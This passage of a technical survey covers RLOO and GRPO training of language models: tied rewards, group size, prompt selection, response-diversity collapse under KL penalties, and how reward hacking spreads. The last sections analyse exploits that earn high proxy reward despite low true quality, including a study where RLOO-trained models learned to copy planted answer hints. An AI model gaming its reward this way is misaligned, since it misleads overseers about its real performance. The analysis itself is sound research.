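Larger groups are less likely to have all their rewards tie, but they use more responses per prompt. With a budget of 64 responses and p = 0.9, groups of 4 cover 16 prompts and give about 5.5 mixed groups, which contain about 22 responses. Groups of 16 cover 4 prompts and give about 3.3 mixed groups, which contain about 52 responses.

Most of that apparent gain in usable data isn't real, because a larger group spreads roughly the same signal over more responses, most of which get small advantages. The average squared advantage per response, ties included, is k/(k − 1) times p(1 − p), which is 0.12 for groups of four and 0.096 for groups of sixteen. A larger group helps more when a rare success matters, since a single correct response among sixteen gets an advantage of 1 while the failures get −0.067 each, but no group size helps with a prompt that the policy never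 solves.

The expected RLOO gradient is the same for any k of at least two. The expected GRPO gradient depends on k because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which tends to be too low in small groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that GRPO needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) responses to come within a fraction ε of its large-group gradient. For ε = 0.05, this is 10 responses at p = 0.5 and 28 at p = 0.9. The ideal group size found for GRPO may therefore not be ideal for RLOO.

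A run can also change k during training. One of the Stanford projects switched from four responses to eight once more than half of recent groups had tied, which brought the tie rate below 40%. Combined with discarding tied groups, this gave the project's best single-attempt pass rate, 58.6% compared with 54.5% for ordinary RLOO. However, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts was lower, at 72% compared with 76%. Choosing k based on earlier steps causes no bias, but extending a group because of the rewards it has just received does.

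### Sampling at a higher temperature

Temperature T controls how evenly the policy chooses among tokens. Sampling divides each token's logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a T of 1.2 changes them to 0.86 and 0.14. Over hundreds of tokens, this can make responses noticeably more varied but also less coherent.

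The bias depends on which probabilities the update uses. If the software computes log-probabilities at the sampling temperature T, training is on-policy, but it improves the policy at that temperature, which may differ from the one people later use. If it computes them at T = 1, the samples come from a different distribution than the update assumes. The baseline's contribution then no longer averages to zero, and the update favours whatever the higher temperature over-samples.

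Importance weights correct the mismatch by multiplying each response's update by π(y|x)/π_T(y|x), where π_T is the policy at the sampling temperature. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so the weights vary widely between responses. If every token in a 200-token response were a choice like the one above, typical responses would have weights between 0.04 and 1.4. Capping the weights limits the noise but brings back some of the bias.

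Tewolde and Nabi, in *Off-Policy Sampling for RLOO*, another student project on Countdown, sampled at a temperature of 1.2 with capped weights and groups of eight. The mean score was 0.465, against 0.467 for ordinary sampling. When they reused off-policy responses more aggressively, with an outdated sampling policy and four updates per batch, the score peaked at 0.477 and then collapsed to about 0.21. With one run per setting, the first two scores are effectively equal, so they give no reason to expect a gain from a higher temperature. The collapse shows that a large mismatch between the sampling policy and the policy being trained can make the score fall sharply.

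### Choosing prompts by difficulty

A pass-or-fail prompt gives the largest expected signal at p = 0.5, so many methods favour prompts of medium difficulty. Estimating p with full sampling before training takes a lot of compute, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that these estimates become outdated as the policy improves. Some methods therefore use each prompt's history and skip prompts whose responses recently tied. According to *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), this can keep excluding a prompt that has always failed, even after it becomes solvable, because the change can only be detected by sampling the prompt again.

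Selecting prompts by success rate also changes the objective, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) emphasises. If the run samples prompts with a weight w(p) that depends on their success rate p, RLOO maximises the average of a function whose slope at p is w(p), rather than the average of p itself. With w = p(1 − p), for example, raising a prompt's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 counts for much more than raising another's from 0.9 to 1.0. Developers may want this change.

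Giving every prompt some chance of being sampled ensures that none is permanently excluded. Xu and Ding weight prompts by √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05, with p estimated from past results. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) starts with a 50% chance of keeping recently tied prompts, then adjusts that chance. The adjustment is meant to keep more of the failed prompts, because the policy may soon start to solve them.

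Tied rewards only partly explain why hard prompts improve slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that the hardest prompts contributed to an update 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 5.3 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 hardest prompts contributed at least as often as typical learnable prompts and still improved slowly.

### Discarding and replacing tied groups

Dynamic sampling, which the GRPO variant DAPO popularized, samples extra prompts, discards the tied groups and fills the batch with mixed ones. If a share f of groups ties, each usable group requires sampling 1/(1 − f) groups on average. That is 2.5 groups at a tie rate of 60% and 5 at 80%, so the amount of sampling grows as the policy masters its prompts. Reports of such runs often count only updates as "steps", and Xu and Ding warn that the number of sampling steps can be several times higher.

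The resulting batch over-represents prompts of medium difficulty. This changes the length of the expected reward gradient in RLOO but not its direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. However, the KL term still pulls the policy towards the reference policy on tied groups, and discarding them removes that pull on prompts that the policy always solves or always fails. The average reward in the filtered batch also no longer estimates how well the policy does on the dataset.

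Retrying the same prompt until it gives a mixed group instead shifts weight toward prompts that rarely produce one. With k = 4, it multiplies the weight of a prompt with p = 0.9 by 2.9 and that of a prompt with p = 0.5 by only 1.14. Xu and Ding analyze a related scheme, which adds responses one at a time until the group has at least one pass and one failure. They calculate that it needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

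Another option, which takes less computation, is to discard tied groups without replacing them and average over the rest. This avoids computing updates for the tied groups, but their responses must still be sampled. It also multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of groups that are tied, which acts much like a rising learning rate. In the Stanford project that tried it, a hand-made learning-rate schedule reproduced about 70% of the gain in accuracy during training. On the final test, discarding alone scored 52.6% on single attempts, slightly below ordinary RLOO's 54.5%.

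Whenever a group tied with no correct response, the other Stanford project replaced one response with a stored correct answer to the same puzzle. It used a capped importance weight to correct for the stored answer not being sampled from the current policy. Ties fell from about 57% to zero. The share of puzzles solved within four attempts rose from 51.9% to 54.2% across three seeds, which is within the noise. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead adds a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning. This separates responses that are all correct, unless the judge gives them all the same score, but it also trains the policy on the judge's errors.

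Filtering with a learned reward model requires a threshold below which a group's reward spread counts as a tie. The choice of threshold matters little in RLOO, because groups below any sensible threshold already have tiny advantages. It matters more in GRPO, which enlarges those advantages if the groups aren't filtered out.

### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated responses from a group can reverse the sign of a response's advantage, because the gradient estimate depends on how often each response appears. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of a response that scores 0.6, three copies of one that scores 0.4, and one response that scores 1.0. For each copy of the most common response, the other seven scores average 0.571, so its advantage is about 0.03. With duplicates removed, the other two scores average 0.7, and its advantage becomes −0.1. The update then lowers the probability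 of that response, even though it scores slightly above the original group's mean of 0.575.

The software can save computation on exact duplicates without biasing the gradient. It calculates the advantages from the full group, computes the gradient once for each distinct text, and multiplies it by the number of copies. This doesn't work for near-duplicates, and merging them requires a similarity threshold that may hide real differences, such as a single wrong digit.

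Other methods sample many responses and train on a varied subset. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one, PODS, which keeps the subset with the largest reward variance. This reduces the computation needed for the update but not for sampling. It also violates a condition that the leave-one-out proof requires, because whether a response stays in the group now depends on its own reward. When a learned reward model scores a set of near-duplicates, the rule also favors the highest and lowest scores, which are the ones most likely to be scoring errors.

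## Why the policy's responses become less varied

RLOO training can itself make near-identical groups more common by reducing the variety of the policy's responses, even when the reward is correct. The objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, and gradient steps favour whichever good response was more likely at the start.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

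For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

To see why, take the logarithm of π* and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

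$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. For any two responses a and b it implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A to response B. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response and β is 0.1, the trained policy's odds of producing A rather than B become e^(log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Between the two, it produces A about 98% of the time.

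*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) writes the same optimum as π_ref times p^(1/β), where p is the share of judges who prefer the response. It puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The narrowing comes from maximising reward with a penalty this small. The paper attributes the lost diversity to the KL penalty, but without any penalty the optimal policy would give a single response every time.

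Now suppose two responses have equal rewards and the reference policy favours the first by 9 to 1. The exponential factor is 1, so the optimum is also 9 to 1, whatever β is. The objective keeps equally rewarded responses in their reference proportions, so it neither concentrates the policy on one of them nor evens out their shares.

### When narrowing is the purpose

Some narrowing is intended, because a policy that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer kinds of answer. Narrowing can also be desirable when training on preferences. Slocum and colleagues note that judges disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless data, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 40% of judges chose the worse response by mistake, a policy that gives the better response 98% of the time and the worse one 2% of the time corrects for their mistakes, as a majority vote would.

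The argument fails when people want different things. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four proposals get 55, 20, 15 and 10% support. If the rewards are the logarithms of these shares, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each proposal equal probability, the trained model gives the most popular answer more than 99.99% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish careless judging from a real difference in taste, because a 60/40 split produces the same reward gap of 0.405 points in both cases. Whoever designs the run has to decide which of the two explains the split.

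### How the likelier of two good answers wins

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran for long enough. On the way there, the policy can become much narrower. In the simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, subtracting the logit-growth formulas for two responses gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \pi(a)A(a) - \pi(b)A(b)$$

This equation is the core of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). If two responses have the same positive advantage, the probability of the more likely one grows faster, so the gap between them widens.

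For example, a policy gives correct answer A 18% of the time, equally correct answer B 2% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.8, but A's logit grows at 0.144 and B's at 0.016. Without a KL penalty, exact gradient steps lead to the following odds. (They follow from the fact that the sum of the three logits and the difference e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) both stay constant.)

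| Accuracy | Odds of A against B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 17 to 1 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 49 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 159 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 504 to 1 | 0.2% |

B gains at first, because both correct answers take probability from the wrong one. Later it loses to A although its reward never changes.

Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model of GRPO's average behaviour, the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually has all the probability, as long as the judge is better than chance. For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the expected advantages on a prompt by the same factor. GRPO therefore changes the odds at a different speed from RLOO, but the odds at each level of accuracy are the same as in the table.

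An answer can also start out more likely merely because more paths lead to it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward for both. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training, then converged on the one with more paths, despite a bonus for high entropy.

Sinha and colleagues go further than their equation supports when they conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration method or KL penalty. If all the responses have equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. In the example above, the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears, so the odds of A over B grow only with about the square root of training time. A KL penalty inside the reward also changes the end point. Starting from the reference policy, the odds first rise above 9 to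 1. The penalty is then larger for A than for B, because A's probability has grown by a larger factor, and with exact steps the odds eventually return to 9 to 1.

When rewards are equal, at least, the narrowing comes from ordinary gradient steps, which weight each response's advantage by its probability, and not from the objective. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal step that raises the expected reward as far as possible while a KL term keeps the new policy near the current one. This step multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same number, so a response that was nine times as likely as another remains nine times as likely.

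### Can noise alone narrow a policy?

Suppose that A and B are the only two responses, equally good and equally likely, and that the judge adds random noise to each score. With two responses per group, RLOO changes the policy only when the group contains one of each. It then shifts the difference between their logits in proportion to the difference in noise. These shifts average zero, but a shift in either direction makes the policy less varied. For example, a shift of 0.5 turns 50/50 into 62/38 and lowers the entropy −Σ π log π from 0.693 to 0.663.

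Huang and colleagues prove more generally that an update with zero mean and nonzero variance lowers the expected entropy, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update. In the two-response case, entropy is concave only while the more likely response has a probability below about 82%. At 90/10, the same shifts of 0.5 raise the expected entropy slightly, from 0.325 to 0.333.

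Even so, over a long run of this two-response example, the policy spends most of its time near one extreme or the other. When it is near a 99/1 split, a group of two seldom contains both responses, so the policy seldom gets an update that would move it.

None of the papers proves this for RLOO in particular. Huang and colleagues list RLOO among the methods that reduce the variance of the update, and argue that such methods should slow the loss of entropy. In their tests, methods of estimating the advantage did slow it, and the final training reward was similar. Their experiments with KL penalties used GRPO. Rad and colleagues find that a judge with no information leaves every probability unchanged, but their equations describe the average over samples, so they can't show whether a single run drifts.

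Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse policy gradient without a baseline, using a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Each update pushes up the probability of every correct sample, even after the policy has reached 100% accuracy, and they prove that under their assumptions the expected variety can't increase from one step to the next. With RLOO, this drift should stop at 100% accuracy, because all rewards in a group are then equal and the advantages are zero. Before then it can still occur, since chance determines which correct answers appear in a group with both correct and incorrect responses.

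Whether noise matters in an RLOO run therefore depends on how responses are scored. An exact checker adds no noise, and a trained reward model's errors are usually consistent rather than random. Random drift is most plausible when a language model does the scoring and its scores for the same response vary, because it then keeps giving different scores to equally good responses.

### Measuring variety

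Researchers measure variety in several ways, and the results can point in opposite directions.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Average of −Σ p log p over the policy's next-token probabilities | Includes wrong answers and differences in wording |
| Distinct n-grams | Share of the n-word sequences in a text that are different from each other | Falls with length and rises with gibberish |
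| Clusters of meaning | Number or entropy of the groups into which a second model sorts the responses | Depends on the second model's judgement |
| Distinct correct solutions | Number of different solutions among k samples that a checker accepts | Rises with accuracy |
| pass@k | Probability that at least one of k samples is correct | Ignores variety among the correct answers |

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, address the dependence on accuracy with a further measure. Write P for the probability that a response is correct and q_c for the share of correct responses that use solution c. Then

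$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k, \qquad \text{distinct@}k = \sum_c\big[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\big], \qquad \mathrm{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct responses use different solutions. For example, a problem might have four solutions. Before training, the policy is right 10% of the time, and its correct responses use all four equally often. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but nine in ten of its correct responses use the same solution and the rest are spread across the other three.

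| | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| After | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.19 |

Eight samples now contain more than twice as many distinct solutions, because far more of the samples are correct. But two correct samples are now much more likely to be the same.

Entropy can mislead in the other direction. Huang and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards the entropy of the whole response splits into

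$$H(\pi) = h(P) + P\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-P)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is at most 0.69. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the two values are 60 and 20 and accuracy rises from 30 to 80%, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 28.5, although the variety among correct responses hasn't changed at all. A falling entropy curve is thus weak evidence of diversity collapse unless accuracy is flat.

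### What pass@k has to do with variety

On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the success rate P, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k. Variety matters when the policy can't reliably produce the right approach on the first try and its samples need to cover several.

Suppose method X solves 60% of geometry problems, method Y solves the other 40%, and the policy can't tell which problems need which method. If it tries X 60% of the time and Y otherwise, its pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and its pass@16 is almost 1. If training shifts the mix to 98/2, as in the earlier case, pass@1 rises to 0.60, but pass@16 falls to 0.71 because extra samples mostly repeat X on problems that need Y. The 98/2 policy is better for a user who wants one answer but much worse for a system that generates sixteen answers and checks them.

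### What experiments have found

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO, a preference-training method, and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings that weren't words.

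Wang and colleagues trained a very small network to find paths in a 100-node graph. They counted the distinct correct paths among 100 samples for the same start and target. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached 100% training accuracy but ended up producing only one path for each pair of start and target. As variety disappeared, its accuracy on new pairs fell.

The strongest evidence for language models comes from d'Aliberti and colleagues. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems from five areas, including graph colouring, algebra and Python, and each problem has several solutions. A program checks whether a response is correct and identifies which solution it uses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, using 16 responses per group and five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and area. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test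 problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Dr. GRPO's advantages are proportional to RLOO's, so RLOO would probably narrow the policy in a similar way.

They also tested finished commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered a set of graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 responses, but eight responses to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. For Python problems, 512 samples per problem contained between one and four solutions out of several hundred. These figures show how concentrated the models' responses are, but not which training stage caused this.

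The only direct test with RLOO is *Diversity-Aware RLOO for Pass@k Reasoning in Countdown*, by Yang and Hansen, two students at Stanford. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with groups of eight and evaluated it on 50 number puzzles, with 16 samples per puzzle. IPO is a preference-training method related to DPO, and λ is the weight of a diversity bonus that the next part describes.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | Correct samples out of 16 | Distinct correct expressions |
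|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.281 | 0.760 | 4.50 | 1.40 |
| IPO | 0.270 | 0.800 | 4.32 | 1.72 |
| RLOO | 0.550 | 0.720 | 8.80 | 1.54 |
| RLOO, λ = 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.780 | 7.50 | 1.98 |
| RLOO, λ = 1 | 0.328 | 0.680 | 5.24 | 1.76 |

Ordinary RLOO nearly doubled pass@1. It also found slightly more distinct expressions than the fine-tuned model but had a lower pass@16, so two measures again gave conflicting results. The gain in pass@1 is well outside the sampling error, but the drop in pass@16 from 0.760 to 0.720 could be sampling error because it is a difference of only two solved puzzles (38 versus 36).

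### Raising β, or splitting the penalty

A larger β limits how much reward differences change the probabilities. The table applies the formula for the optimum to the 60/40 preference with an even reference, and to a problem that the reference policy solves 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| β | Probability of the preferred response | Share of correct answers |
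|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 23.2% |

Setting β to reproduce the judges' preferences also loses most of the improvement in accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw this trade-off in their graph experiments, where a stronger penalty kept more paths but lowered training accuracy. When d'Aliberti and colleagues varied β, matching the diversity of their own remedy lowered accuracy on average across three areas. In two of the three, though, the starting model was already varied enough for the KL penalty to do better.

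Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy with the reference policy, −E[log π_ref], minus the policy's own entropy. Giving the entropy a separate weight α changes the shaped reward and the optimum to

$$R(y) = r(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

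When α equals β, this is the usual objective. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, two equally good responses whose probabilities start at a ratio of 9 to 1 end at 3 to 1, which changing β alone cannot achieve. But the same exponent also makes bad text more likely. Ignoring the effect of the reward, a garbled response that is a million times less likely than a normal one under the reference policy becomes only a thousand times less likely, and there are far more garbled responses than good ones.

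Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method and got a better balance of diversity and quality than from a higher sampling temperature, though quality still declined when α was large. No one has tested the method with RLOO, where it could also push the policy towards long responses, because the bonus −(α − β) log π_θ adds up over tokens. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, an extra 100 tokens would add 5 points to the reward in this example, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

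Huang and colleagues instead apply the penalty only to the relative probabilities of correct responses. If correct answer A goes from 18% to 90% and correct answer B from 2% to 10%, both become five times as likely and their proportions don't change. An ordinary penalty is β log 5 for each answer, while the conditional penalty is zero. In GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, the conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that preserved about as much entropy among correct responses. It needs a pass-or-fail reward and at least two correct responses in the group, so it usually has no effect on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

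### Matching a distribution

Another approach is to specify how probability should be spread over the sampled responses and train the policy towards that distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term to GRPO that does this. Within each group, the target share of a response is proportional to exp(r/α). The policy's share is computed from the response's average log-probability per token, and the loss term is the mean squared difference between the two shares. If two sampled responses have equal rewards, this term raises the probability of the less likely one relative to the other.

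On difficult optimisation problems such as routing, where solutions can be valid but poor, the method's solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. These results support the claim that the method finds better solutions, but they are only indirect evidence of variety.

Li and colleagues attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Policy gradient methods implicitly minimise D_KL(π‖p*), which can stay low even when the policy π misses some of the good responses in the target p*, whereas D_KL(p*‖π) penalises every omission. But both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the target, so the direction alone doesn't make collapse the optimum. The direction matters if training stops early or the network can't represent the target.

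### Credit for distinct answers

If a program can tell different solutions apart, the reward can favour the rarer ones. Yang and Hansen give each correct response an extra λ/n, where n is the number of correct responses in the group that use the same expression. In a group of eight with six copies of expression A, one B and one wrong answer, ordinary RLOO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.143, so A gets six times as much total reinforcement as B. With λ = 0.5, each copy of A gets 0.095 and B gets 0.571, which makes the totals equal.

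The bonus can also penalise correct answers. In a group with seven copies of A and one B, all correct, each A has an advantage of −0.06, where ordinary RLOO would give zero. In Yang and Hansen's experiment, λ = 0.5 raised pass@16 from 0.720 to 0.780 but lowered pass@1 from 0.550 to 0.469, and λ = 1 made both worse. The gain in pass@16 is three puzzles out of 50. Each pass@16 figure has a standard error of about 0.06 and comes from a single training run.

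Some of the added variety was also superficial. On one puzzle the number of distinct expressions rose from one to four, but the four included 98 − (45 − 20) and (98 + 20) − 45. The program counts these two as different because it treats expressions as the same only when they differ in the order of the terms in a sum or the factors in a product.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. On three kinds of puzzle with many valid answers, policies trained this way could find 44%, 90% and 61% of the answers, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The method is sensitive to its settings. The 44% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the division, and groups of four gave less than 18%. Four samples are too few to estimate how common each outcome is.

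Both methods reward only solutions that appear in the current group. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution when the policy first finds it, then train on all the stored examples equally. On harder graph-colouring problems, adding this method to Dr. GRPO raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 to 1.55. The method requires extra training updates and can't preserve a solution that the policy never found. The researchers also caution that a new solution can pass the checker and still be risky or costly to use.

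Giving the policy a bonus for distinct answers is harder with a learned reward model. For summaries or advice, no program can decide whether two responses are really different. A second model would have to judge that, and the policy could then get the bonus by making changes that this model wrongly scores as new ideas.

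## How reward hacking develops

An exploit is a kind of response that earns a high proxy reward despite a low ground truth reward. RLOO reinforces it as it would a good response, and the leave-one-out formula shows how the exploit spreads.

### One exploit, group by group

Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt score 1 and the exploit scores 3. When the exploit first appears in a group of four, the rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The exploit's baseline is the mean of the other three rewards, which is 1, so its advantage is 2. Each of the other responses has a baseline of (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.667 and an advantage of −0.667. The update makes the exploit more likely, and later groups contain more copies of it.

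| Rewards in the group | Baseline of the exploit | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.667 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1.667 | 1.333 | −1.333 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.333 | 0.667 | −2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | none left |

Each extra copy of the exploit raises the baseline for the other responses, so the advantage per copy shrinks and the advantages of the remaining ordinary responses become more negative. Once all four responses are the exploit, they all score 3 and the reward no longer changes the policy. By then, the average proxy reward has roughly tripled and the ground truth reward has fallen. The tie doesn't reverse these changes, so later groups on this prompt look like the last row.

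The takeover is slow at first and then abrupt. If the policy has only two possible responses, the exploit with probability p and an ordinary one, the earlier formula for logit growth gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4p^2(1-p)^2$$

The exploit takes about 250 units of training time to grow from 0.1% to 10%, then only 3.3 more to reach 50% and another 3.3 to reach 90%. For most of that time the average proxy reward stays between 1.0 and 1.2, so a nearly flat reward early in a run is weak evidence that the reward model has no serious exploits.

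A KL penalty changes where the process ends. At the optimum, a lead of 2 points multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(2/β). If the reference policy gives the exploit a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, the factor is about 485 million and the exploit's final probability is 99.8%. If β is 0.2, the factor is about 22,000 and the final probability is about 2%. A penalty that keeps one exploit rare can therefore fail to suppress another that scores a little higher.

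### Why an exploit must first be sampled

RLOO can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it. A batch of 256 prompts with four responses each contains 1,024 responses. An exploit that occurs in one in 1,000 responses appears about once per batch. One that occurs in one in a million appears about once in a thousand batches, so many runs will end before sampling it.

Some exploits can develop gradually from milder versions, however. If the reward model scores longer responses higher, a group of responses between 180 and 220 tokens long already contains a mild version of the exploit. The update makes the longer ones more likely, the next groups are slightly longer, and eventually the policy writes responses of a length that the reference policy would almost never have produced. An exploit that works only as a whole, such as one exact phrase, can't develop this way, so it depends on the starting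 policy already producing it occasionally.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how these early samples affect a related kind of training, in which a student model learns from a teacher's scores of the student's own responses. As in RLOO, the advantages of sampled responses drive the update. Before training, the researchers sorted the student's responses into ten groups by the teacher's average advantage. In one setting, responses with higher advantages were more often correct. In another, with Qwen3-4B, they were less often correct, and training collapsed. Leaving the faulty responses out of the update let the policy recover, and starting from a cleaner policy prevented the collapse.

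*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also provides direct evidence that RLOO learns exploits when they are available. The researchers used RLOO to train models on maths and code tasks with planted loopholes. One loophole was a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. A Qwen2.5-3B model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. They trained each model with a loophole until it earned more reward than a model trained without one, so the experiment shows that RLOO can find these exploits but not how often it finds them in ordinary runs.

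More varied sampling makes rare responses more likely to appear, whether they are excellent or exploits. A response with a probability of 1% appears in 4% of groups of four and 15% of groups of sixteen. If a rare excellent response scores 2, an equally rare exploit scores 3, and everything else scores 1, the exploit's logit grows about twice as fast as the excellent response's. Extra exploration helps only to the extent that the reward model is reliable on unusual responses with high scores, which a test on typical responses hardly measures.

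A policy can exploit a reward for diversity. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems, a policy can get a diversity bonus much more easily than it can answer correctly. If all four responses in a group are wrong, their correctness rewards are equal, so the bonus alone determines the advantages. The paper's method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only to correct responses.

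### How hacking and diversity collapse reinforce each other

An exploit displaces good responses as well as ordinary ones. For example, a genuinely better response might score 2 while the others in its group each score 1 or 3.

| Exploits among the other three responses | Baseline of the better response | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 2.333 | −0.333 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |

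RLOO reinforces the better response before the exploit spreads, but on average suppresses that response once the exploit makes up more than half of the policy's outputs. The hacking then directly causes the loss of diversity.

The loss of diversity makes the hacking hard to reverse. If the developers correct the reward model so that the exploit scores 0, but the policy still writes only the exploit, the rewards change from 3, 3, 3, 3 to 0, 0, 0, 0 and every advantage is still zero. The correction has no effect until the policy samples a response without the exploit. A KL penalty weakly pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but only if the four texts differ in some way.

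The two failures coincide when the reward is agreement with the group. Some methods have no answer key, so they give a reward of 1 to samples with the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that maximising this reward makes the policy always give the answer that was most likely at the start. If that answer is wrong, this is reward hacking. For example, a policy that starts out giving one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time would learn to always give that wrong answer, and would earn the maximum proxy reward.

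Reward hacking and diversity collapse can also occur separately. Some researchers trace collapse to faulty rewards or reward hacking. Sinha and colleagues' explanation complements theirs by also covering policies that narrow under a correct reward. Some exploits also leave plenty of variety. For example, a policy can open every response with the same flattering sentence and still vary the rest. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that measures of individual outputs can't reveal when a policy has collapsed onto a few high-scoring outputs, so diagnosis requires comparing responses with each other.

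### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how far one can optimise a policy against a reward model. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then used PPO to optimise policies against the proxies, in most runs without a KL penalty.

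They measured the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

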